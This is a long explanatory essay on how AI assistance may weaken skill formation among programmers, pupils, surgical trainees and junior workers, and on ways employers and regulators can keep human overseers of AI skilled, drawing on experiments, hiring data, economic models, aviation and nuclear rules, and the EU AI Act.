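Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with it. All of them could read instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the ideas behind Trio, could read code that used it and could find faults in such code. A person needs all three abilities to check what an AI system has written.

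The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the paper describes the difference as 17 percent. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or much larger, but it is unlikely to be zero. The measured gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the work and had to fix them alone, whereas the typical programmer with AI had run into one.

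The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant didn't save more time because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone in the AI group finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant:

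| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

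The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. All 24 chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the experiment that the comparison does not establish a cause. Effort alone apparently did not raise scores, since people who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it.

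*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a larger trial that found a similar loss and tested a way to prevent it. The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems with no help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

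| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower on the exam than pupils who never had AI. The program's mistakes may not explain the gap. It got the practice problems right only about half the time, but its faulty methods lowered practice scores without clearly lowering scores on the matching exam problems. Pupils' most common message was a request for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that many used the program as a crutch.

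Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but not in the exam. A manager who sees only the work that juniors have done with AI may likewise be unable to tell which of them are learning.

### From an hour to a career

It takes years to become an overseer, so these experiments can show only how a loss might begin. If the quiz on Trio measures how much someone learned, programmers with AI learned about three quarters as much from the same two tasks. They would need to complete about 30 percent more tasks in the same time to learn as much overall, but they were only about 9 percent faster. The loss might shrink with repetition, because someone who works with Trio every week will keep meeting the same ideas, or it might persist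 if that person asks the AI each time.

The participants had less reason to learn than a real employee. Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to work quickly, and none needed Trio for their own job. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window. Newer AI agents write and test whole programs with little user involvement, and Shen and Tamkin expect these to leave people with even less understanding.

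For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matthew Beane spent two years observing surgical training at five sites and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading teaching hospitals. Traditional open surgery usually needs four hands, so the surgeon has to let a trainee take part. Trainees start with simple tasks and do more as they improve. With a surgical robot, which the surgeon controls from a console, the surgeon can operate alone.

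*Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (Masuda, 2020) describes surgical trainees who were left to hold a tool that removed smoke and fluid from the patient, or to watch from a second console. Beane estimates that they got a tenth to a twentieth as much practice as in open surgery. When they did operate, senior surgeons constantly corrected them and kept taking back the controls.

Only a minority of the trainees became competent, and they did so by breaking the usual rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They practised on simulators and studied videos of operations when they were supposed to be learning from real ones. They also operated at the limit of their ability with little of the supervision that hospital policy required. Beane adds in an article for Medical Xpress (2018) that senior surgeons could see these trainees were good and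 gave them more time at the controls, which left less for everyone else. Many of these trainees were heading for jobs that needed general surgeons.

Beane observed and interviewed people but did not score operations, so his work can't show how much less skilled the graduates were or whether patients suffered. It does show, as the experiments could not, that a robot with no skill of its own displaced trainees by letting the expert operate without their help. An AI agent that carries out a senior programmer's instructions could displace juniors in the same way, even if they would have used the agent sensibly themselves.

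### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Newcomers can't learn on the job if entry-level jobs disappear. The most closely watched evidence on these jobs comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In August 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Since generative AI came into wide use, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The study controlled for changes that affected all kinds of workers at a firm, such as a bad year for the business.

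Brynjolfsson and colleagues have updated the figure twice. In November 2025 they put it at 16 percent and found the fall mainly in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it. In August 2026, with data through June, they put it at 19 percent and still found no widespread job loss across the economy.

The rise from 13 to 19 percent exaggerates how fast the gap has grown, because the newest figure does not adjust for conditions at each firm. Measured the same way throughout, the gap rose from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, according to a Chinese report on the revision, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026). The report adds that the researchers caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it appeared before generative AI was widespread, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Once they account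 for each firm's overall hiring, the result also depends more on how they set up the calculation.

A gap of 19 percent measures the difference between two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers that firms dismissed. If employment of young people rises from 100 to 110 in less exposed occupations and falls from 100 to 89 in exposed ones, 89 is 19 percent below 110. Yet exposed occupations have lost only 11 young workers, and firms may just not have replaced those who left or turned 26.

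Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) summarises a study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum that compared firms rather than occupations, using résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring, rather than dismissing juniors, compared with firms that did not adopt it. Their senior employment stayed about the same. Comparing firms addresses the question more directly because it separates those that use AI from those that don't. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have had other reasons to cut back on juniors, such as having hired too many a few years earlier.

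In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, published in November 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed German managers at 1,435 firms, asking them to imagine that they needed more staff for work that beginners usually do. The questionnaire randomly described this work as either standardised, such as maintaining data, or requiring judgment, such as preparing advice for a particular customer. The managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point lower for work that required judgment.

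The managers also wanted people to check the AI's output, rating the importance of human review at 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised work. Many therefore want experienced reviewers while considering AI for the routine work that such reviewers have usually started their careers doing.

Before reading about the imagined work, the managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

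| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Beginners | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31% | 25% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 6% | 10% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to increase their hiring of experienced people. Instead, managers expected to hire fewer experienced people and fewer beginners, with beginners affected somewhat more. Their answers are forecasts of the direction of the change, not its size. Among firms whose sales were falling and likely to fall further, 42 percent expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, so some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

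### Other reasons for the fall

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates usually reduce hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why beginners fared so much worse than experienced colleagues.

Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in junior hiring. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can do, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who have nobody beside them to learn from. Rost and Stephany cite a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI and the decline weakens after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that their result held when they left out occupations suited to remote work. Both findings could be right, since two causes that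 affect mostly the same jobs are difficult to separate.

Results from outside the United States are also mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a German study that attributes most of the weakness in young people's employment to the country's recession. A study of job advertisements in 110 economies found that advertising fell in occupations exposed to AI, but not clearly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

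*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, whether they were compared with graduates of earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. But a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, so she adds to the gap in the payroll data but not to the unemployment figures. The payroll data matter more for the future supply of overseers, because people don't learn to find faults in code by working in a shop.

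There is good evidence that fewer young Americans are starting out in the occupations most exposed to AI. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, although the study of firms supports that explanation. Even with a fifth fewer young workers than it would otherwise have, an occupation is still training most of the experts it used to.

### Who pays for training?

Gary Becker argued that firms have little reason to pay to teach skills that workers can take elsewhere. In his account, workers pay for this training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn.

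Suppose a beginner produces work worth $40,000 in her first year, while senior colleagues spend $15,000 worth of time teaching her. After that, she will produce $80,000 a year at any firm in the trade, and competition will push her pay to about that level. The firm can't recover the cost of training later, so it pays her no more than $25,000 in the first year. Training therefore lowers her pay by $15,000 in the first year and raises it by about $40,000 in every later year.

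Now suppose AI does much of the beginner's work, and what remains for her to do is worth only $30,000. Training her costs $15,000, so the firm can pay her at most $15,000. If she needs $20,000 to live on and nobody will lend her the rest, she can't take the job, even though the training would raise her output by $50,000 a year. A minimum wage of $20,000 would have the same effect.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) study what happens to this bargain as AI becomes able to do more of the junior's work. In their model, the junior has no savings and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the senior teaches slowly and keeps much of what the junior produces in the meantime. As Luis Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make fully trained people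 more productive, which makes training them more valuable.

Which effect is stronger depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

$$\text{expertise leverage ratio} = \frac{\text{output of a fully trained worker using AI}}{\text{output of AI alone}}$$

In one version of the paper, the denominator of the ratio is instead the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI, which is nearly the same. If the ratio is above e, the mathematical constant of about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, it may be less profitable.

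A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained worker produces X a year and that a trainee can leave at any time and earn whatever his current knowledge is worth. During training, the senior keeps everything he produces. He will stay only if finishing is worth at least as much to him as leaving now. With a discount rate of r and s years of training left, the most his knowledge can be worth without tempting him to leave is

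$$X e^{-rs}$$

At a discount rate of 10 percent, a trainee with ten years to go can know enough to produce only 37 percent of X. If training lasts T years, the total value of his output to the senior, discounted to the start, is

$$T \times X e^{-rT}$$

Longer training gives the senior more years of output, but the trainee must start with less knowledge, so each year is worth less. The total is highest when the training time T is 1/r, which is ten years if r is 10 percent. During training, the trainee's output grows from X/e to X.

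AI does not disturb this arrangement as long as its own output is below X/e. If its output is higher, a novice can earn more by using AI than by starting a traditional apprenticeship. Training then has to start at the AI's level, and the senior can sell only the knowledge between that level and full expertise. The table uses the same discount rate and invented outputs:

| AI alone | Fully trained worker | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the senior |
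|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 10 years | 368 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 179 |
| 80 | 250 | 3.1 | 10 years | 920 |

In the first case, AI is too weak to matter. In the second, it does most of what an expert can, and the senior's gain from training falls by half. If taking on a trainee costs the senior 200, no training happens. In the third case, AI has also made experts far more productive, and training is worth more than before. For a law firm, the value of training likewise depends on whether AI raises the amount its best-trained associates can bill faster than it replaces the work of new ones.

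Training does not necessarily end when the ratio of an expert's output with AI to the output of AI alone falls below e (about 2.72). If AI alone produced 100 and an expert using it produced 200, the ratio would be 2, but the senior would still gain about 693 from training. The danger to training is greatest when AI catches up with experts without making them more productive.

To check AI's work, an overseer has to know how to do that work. A lawyer who began her career with difficult negotiations may be good at them and still miss an error in a routine contract that AI drafted. The model leaves out this problem. Its assumption is that once AI can do the work below a certain level, nobody needs to learn it, so shorter training loses nothing of value.

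### Passing on tacit knowledge

The economist Enrique Ide examines what happens to the economy when novices learn less from experts. In his model, each generation acquires tacit knowledge by working beside the previous one. Nobody can write a reliable contract for this teaching, because an outsider can't verify what the expert passed on.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 version as close to Becker's problem. Novices can't borrow and must earn a minimum amount, so they can't always pay experts enough for training, even when it is worth more than it costs. Experts therefore automate more beginner's work and spend less time with novices than would be best for society.

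In the model in the September 2025 version of Ide's paper, automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by about 0.35. These losses compound. If output would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, the smaller loss leaves it about 1.5 percent lower after 30 years, and the larger loss about 10 percent lower. However, automation raises output when firms first adopt it. The figures are also only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much tacit knowledge passes between generations.

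In a later version, the economy grows instead because the most knowledgeable experts run production and each teach several novices, which spreads the best ways of working. Entry-level automation can slow this growth by moving novices away from those experts, even if it eliminates no entry-level jobs. Suppose the best surgeon in a city trains six of its ten new surgeons. If new equipment lets her manage with two, and the other four train with average surgeons, the city still has ten trainees, but fewer learn what she knows. Technology that lets the best experts teach more novices has the opposite effect.

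If this version is right, employment figures could miss much of the problem, as they would have with Beane's trainees, who all had jobs. Researchers would also need to know whom beginners work with and how much they take part in the work.

### Could newcomers learn in other ways?

Some beginner's work teaches very little. The surgical trainees who held a tool to clear smoke were not learning to operate. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, programmers without AI spent much of their time on Python details unrelated to Trio. If a machine does this work and juniors spend the time on varied cases with quick feedback, they may develop judgment sooner than their predecessors.

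But work that teaches beginners nothing can still pay for their training. A law firm may hire juniors because somebody has to sort thousands of documents, and they learn the profession from the meetings they attend in between. When software sorts the documents, the firm loses that reason to hire them, and to keep training juniors it would have to pay them just to attend the meetings.

AI may also be able to teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people learning mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those without help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference could be due to chance. By contrast, GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores but neither improved nor measurably harmed their exam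 results.

In a Brookings commentary, a university professor objects that most people do not use AI as a tutor. He or she sees students ask for solutions and finished paragraphs, and argues that a program that withheld them would lose its users to a competitor. The pupils with GPT Base behaved much like these students. But of the 25 programmers whose recordings Shen and Tamkin could watch, 21 asked the assistant to explain something, although they had no reason to learn Trio beyond the coming quiz. Someone who expects to need a skill may use the same tool quite differently from someone who wants to finish their homework.

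A tutor that lacks the right answers is of limited use for training overseers. GPT Tutor worked from solutions that teachers had supplied. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so they could probably teach it without supplied solutions. But an AI system would present its own errors as correct, so newcomers who will have to catch those errors can't learn to recognise them from that system alone. They need someone else to provide cases with known answers.

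New kinds of entry-level work may also replace the old ones. In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, AI takes over beginners' tasks but also helps managers create new ones that beginners can learn from. The same economy can end up in either of two states. In the first, cheaper AI leads to more new tasks, more learning and more skilled managers, who create further tasks. In the second, cheaper AI leads firms to automate beginners' work until learning stops. Workers are better off in the first state, but firms' profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to aim for the first.

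The junior jobs that remain show early signs of change. Rost and Stephany cite a study of software vacancies by Westby and colleagues, which found that junior positions declined after ChatGPT appeared and that the remaining ones called for more experience, problem-solving and communication. These jobs may teach more than the old ones did, but they are harder to get because applicants must already have some of the skill that a first job used to provide. Rayo suggests that universities could bring students to that level by teaching general principles that apply to many kinds of work. That might cover some of what beginners used to learn, but Beane's trainees could not get enough practice even after finishing medical school.

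## What keeps an overseer's skill in working order?

Overseers fail because they lack skill, because their attention has drifted or because they defer to the machine, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing for the others. A pilot who practises landings every week may still daydream while the computer navigates. Employers and regulators have tried or proposed five main remedies:

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Main cost | Evidence |
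|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum amounts of practice | Skill | Slower work, or time away from it | Pilots with more recent practice fly better by hand, but little supports any particular minimum |
| Simulators | Skill in rare events | Equipment and staff time | Good for specific medical skills, doubtful for surprises |
| Planted errors | Attention | Extra items to review and withdraw | Fits detection theory, but says little about lasting skill |
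| Periods without AI | Skill | Lower output | Mixed |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Independence, and some skill | A full reading of each case | Reduces over-reliance in the short term |

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear reactor operators face some of the strictest practice rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator at a US power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. This amounts to 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before they return. All operators must also pass an operating test every year.

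Operators presumably get little practice in diagnosing faults when a plant is running smoothly. To make up for this, the training rules require them to perform 27 exercises, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. The exercises include a loss of coolant, a loss of electrical power, a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic control system. Operators can use a simulator for any they can't do at the plant, and the regulator, the NRC, can approve a differently designed programme. In February 2026 the NRC (2026) announced that it was revising its rules on operators' licences, but these requirements were still in force in early August.

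Airline pilots have a much less demanding rule. *Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and pilots may do all of them in a simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule does not require pilots to practise navigating without the computer, the skill that had declined most among the Boeing 747 pilots.

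After an analysis showed a rise in errors by pilots flying by hand, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) urged, but did not require, airlines to give pilots more opportunities to practice this, for example when the workload was low.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged hand-flying allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments.

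Pilots' own accounts of how much they practise don't reliably show whether they have kept their skill. The pilots in Gillen's tests flew below the required standard, yet 80 percent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Official evaluations can also miss weak manual flying. One pilot who conducted them told the DOT Office of Inspector General that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

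The FAA has since required some manual exercises in training, including hand-flying arrivals and departures and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) also encourages pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and potentially entire flights, in suitable conditions. But it advises airlines against hand-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

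The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about manual flying practice with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends that airlines assess carefully when to allow such practice and use flight data to check whether it makes flying less precise. Neither agency's guidance is binding. Some European airlines require full automation at all times except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

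The research on pilots supports regular practice, since recent flying predicted performance better than total experience did. It doesn't show how much practice is enough, and the minimums for reactor operators and airline pilots may be too high or too low for other jobs. A hospital that wants a practice rule should first decide which skill its doctors would need if the AI failed. Counting hours at work wouldn't be enough, because doctors can work many hours without using that skill.

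### Simulators

An overseer may see a serious failure only once in several years, but a simulator can present ten in an afternoon and show the result of each decision. Reactor simulators are expensive because they must closely reproduce the plant's behaviour and the layout of its controls. For radiologists or programmers, a collection of old cases with known answers can serve the same purpose at much lower cost.

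Medical evidence offers encouraging but indirect support for using simulators with experienced staff. A 2011 meta-analysis by William McGaghie and colleagues compared traditional clinical training with simulation combined with deliberate practice. Gan and Gan report that it found better results from simulation for specific skills, but they caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in ordinary work. The support is indirect because learning a skill is different from keeping it for twenty years.

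A larger problem is that people may learn the exercise rather than the skill. In a 2013 NASA study, pilots faced emergencies both in the scripted form common in airline training and in a less predictable form. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's summary, the study found that responses practised in training may not carry over well to real flights. The FAA also warns that many of the required exercises may not measure pilots' underlying skill, because pilots know them so well. It suggests less familiar tasks, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

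Pilots in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, so they may practise responding to a fault without practising noticing it. In real work, the fault comes after hundreds of uneventful hours. Trainers can reduce this problem by varying the fault and its timing, and by running some sessions in which nothing fails. Even so, a simulator session is a poor test of whether a pilot stays attentive during routine flights.

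### Planted errors

Planted errors test overseers' attention during ordinary work. At airport checkpoints, software inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and then shows screeners whether they caught the fake threats. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so without these images they would have little to find and no way of learning what they had missed.

Finding errors more often can also change how readily people object, even if their skill stays the same. Suppose a machine makes five errors in 1,000 items, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 considers misses and false alarms equally bad. There are 199 correct items for every error, so she does best by objecting only when the evidence is very strong, and she catches one of the five errors. If the firm adds 20 items with planted errors, there are only about 40 correct items for every error. If she adjusts to this, she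 catches two of the five real errors but also raises about three more false alarms.

This is an improvement if missed errors do far more harm than false alarms, as they do at an airport. A firm that already receives too many false alarms may not want it. The calculation also assumes that reviewers adjust fully to the new error rate, and that they can't tell planted errors from real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer should respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. The right choice depends on why the reviewer missed it. A reviewer who catches almost everything in the morning but little in the late afternoon probably needs rest. If someone misses the same kind of error at any hour, they may never have learned to recognise it.

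A score on planted errors covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A screener who catches every familiar image may still miss a new type of bomb. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such data for workplace surveillance, and that any measure used as a target may stop being a good measure. Reviewers might learn the style of the planted errors. The firm must withdraw every planted error that a reviewer misses before a pharmacist dispenses the wrong dose or a customer receives the faulty code.

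### Periods without AI

The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Singh and colleagues report that some institutions require newcomers to handle a minimum number of cases alone before getting access to AI. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

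Practising without AI need not reduce output much. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day with AI and 40 without it. If she works without it one day in ten, she reads 20 fewer scans out of 600, or about 3 percent. The risk to patients may matter more, because on those days she may miss tumours that the AI would have marked.

Whether AI-free days work is less clear. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell even though they did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. If the fall came from a habit of waiting for the machine's marks, regular AI-free days did not break that habit. The fall may instead have come from other changes at the clinics, in which case the study is little evidence for or against AI-free days.

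Practice also needs feedback. A radiologist who reads scans without the AI every second Friday learns little if nobody tells her what she missed. The hospital could run the AI on her scans after she has finished and ask a colleague to settle any disagreements. She would still practise on every case, she would learn about some of her mistakes, and patients would still benefit from the AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

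Overseers can follow the same order in their normal routine, writing down a judgment before they see the AI's answer and then deciding. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mitchell and colleagues add that it leaves a record for later analysis. The routine mainly keeps the overseer's judgment independent of the AI's, but it also gives the overseer unaided practice.

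Zana Buçinca and two colleagues reported in a 2021 paper that designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues write that early evidence suggests users like such designs less. If a firm makes this thinking step optional, its staff may therefore skip it. Short experiments also can't show whether thinking first preserves skill over years.

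People who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer may then defend their own. The raters in the *EduPanel* experiment worked in this order and seldom changed their scores afterwards. Judging first also does not teach people how much weight to give the machine, which the radiologists reading chest X-rays got wrong. When the two answers differ, a second person who has seen neither could judge the case.

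Judging a case before seeing the system's output takes longer because the overseer has to read the whole case. If that adds six minutes per case, doing it for 1,000 cases takes an extra 100 hours. Doing it for a randomly chosen fifth takes an extra 20 hours and still gives the overseer 200 cases of unaided practice. Once the correct answers are known, those 200 judgments also show how well the overseer judges without the system.

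### Measuring what people can still do

A firm can't tell how well its staff would work without the machine from the results they achieve with it. Gan and Gan propose testing staff on new cases whose answers independent experts have settled, some with the automated checker and some without it. If natural errors are too rare, the firm can plant some. The firm must score false alarms as well as misses.

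Test cases should resemble those people would face during a failure. If a checker becomes unreliable because the work has changed, staff will have to judge unfamiliar cases, so a test made up of last year's routine cases will overstate their ability.

Testing the checker alone on the same cases helps to show why a team performs as it does. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, where the squared d′ values of staff and checker again add up, the figures at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent are:

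| | Errors detected | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 50% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Both, if staff use the checker fully | 91% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

If staff using the checker detect only 80 percent of errors, they add nothing to what it detects alone. They may be accepting whatever it reports, or they may be missing the same errors. They detect 50 percent without it, so they have some skill, and more practice at the task may not help. If they are deferring to the checker, a better remedy would be for them to judge before seeing its results. If they are missing the same errors, the firm needs another source of evidence.

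Repeating the checker's test on current work can also reveal an unnoticed failure. Gaube and colleagues recommend that someone monitor an AI system's results across many cases, separately from the people who review individual ones.

These tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 correct items, the standard error of d′ for staff like those in the example is about 0.25. Someone who seems to catch half of all errors could be catching from about 31 to 69 percent. Using 400 correct items instead of 100 narrows the range to about 38 to 62 percent, because false alarms are rare and a small test gives an imprecise estimate of their rate.

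Losses over time are harder to detect. In Gan and Gan's simulation, staff who stop practising lose 0.37 from their squared d′ in one period. A test with 100 errors and 100 correct items has a standard error of about 0.8 on that scale, so testing one person twice would show almost nothing. If 20 people took the test before and after four periods without practice, the average loss would be about 1.2, with a standard error of roughly 0.25, which is clear enough to act on. Unless the firm uses new cases each time and records how much each person practised between tests, it won't know what caused a change.

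### How large a reserve?

Training that begins after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan illustrate this with staff who lose 10 percent of their skill each period and need a skill level of 1 to meet the required standard. New training takes four periods to have any effect, so existing skill has to cover the decision at the moment of failure and the next three:

| Skill at the failure | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
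|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Staff who only just meet the standard at first fall below it one period later. To stay above it until training takes effect, they must start with

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.37$$

More generally, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to take effect, staff must start at the required level divided by $q^{L-1}$. If training took eight periods instead of four, they would need to start at 2.09 times the required level.

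Skill here is the trained part of squared d′, so a starting level of 1.37 does not mean employing 37 percent more people or catching 37 percent more errors. In Gan and Gan's example, if the standard is to detect half of all errors with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, staff would need to detect about 60 percent when the checker fails to still detect 50 percent three periods later.

The firm can hold less skill in reserve if staff are already in training. If that training will add 0.2 to the skill level two periods after the failure, a starting level of about 1.12 is enough. Working by hand during the failure may also slow the loss of skill. But the firm has to know these figures in advance, and few firms have measured how quickly their experts lose a skill or how long it takes to train a replacement.

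### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or diagnose patients. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and override the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

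As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could cope if an automated component were unavailable. A hospital might assign oversight to a radiologist who was excellent when it bought the system, and never test her without the system. The rules for reactor operators require a minimum amount of practice, a yearly test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing all three, but basing the minimum on how many errors people must be able to detect rather than on hours.

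The Act, which became law in 2024, originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations therefore need to check which date applies to their system.

### When to let a skill go

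Keeping people in practice is only one way to prepare for a failure, and it can take a great deal of training if the standard is high. In Gan and Gan's example, staff who detect half of all errors without the checker would need 3.4 times as much trained skill to detect 90 percent, and 6.3 times as much to detect 99 percent. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent roughly halves the skill needed to detect 90 percent, but someone then has to deal with the extra false alarms.

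Keeping a second checker, even one much weaker than the first, may be cheaper than spending years training people. In one simulation, the organisation with the best checker let its staff's skill decline until they could detect only 21.5 percent of errors on their own. With the weakest checker as a backup, the same staff would have detected about 53 percent. A firm that upgrades its software could therefore keep the old version available.

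The backup helps only if it keeps working when the main checker fails. Two programs that run on the same cloud service may stop working at the same time, and two that were trained on the same faulty data may miss the same errors. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

Some services can close when their automated checker is down, and this may cost less than keeping reviewers in practice. Suppose ten reviewers each spend half a day a week practising without AI, at $300 per half-day. Over 50 weeks, that costs $150,000. If the checker is down for two days a year and closing costs $20,000 a day, closing costs $40,000 a year. On these figures, practice is worth its cost only if the checker is down for more than seven and a half days a year, or if the reviewers' skill is also useful while the checker works.

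A firm can stop the service or postpone decisions only where the work can wait, and a long closure can do harm that the firm doesn't pay for, such as delaying a cancer diagnosis. A closure also protects nobody until someone notices that the checker has failed, so a firm that lets its reviewers lose their skill still needs to test the checker regularly and give someone the authority to shut the service down.
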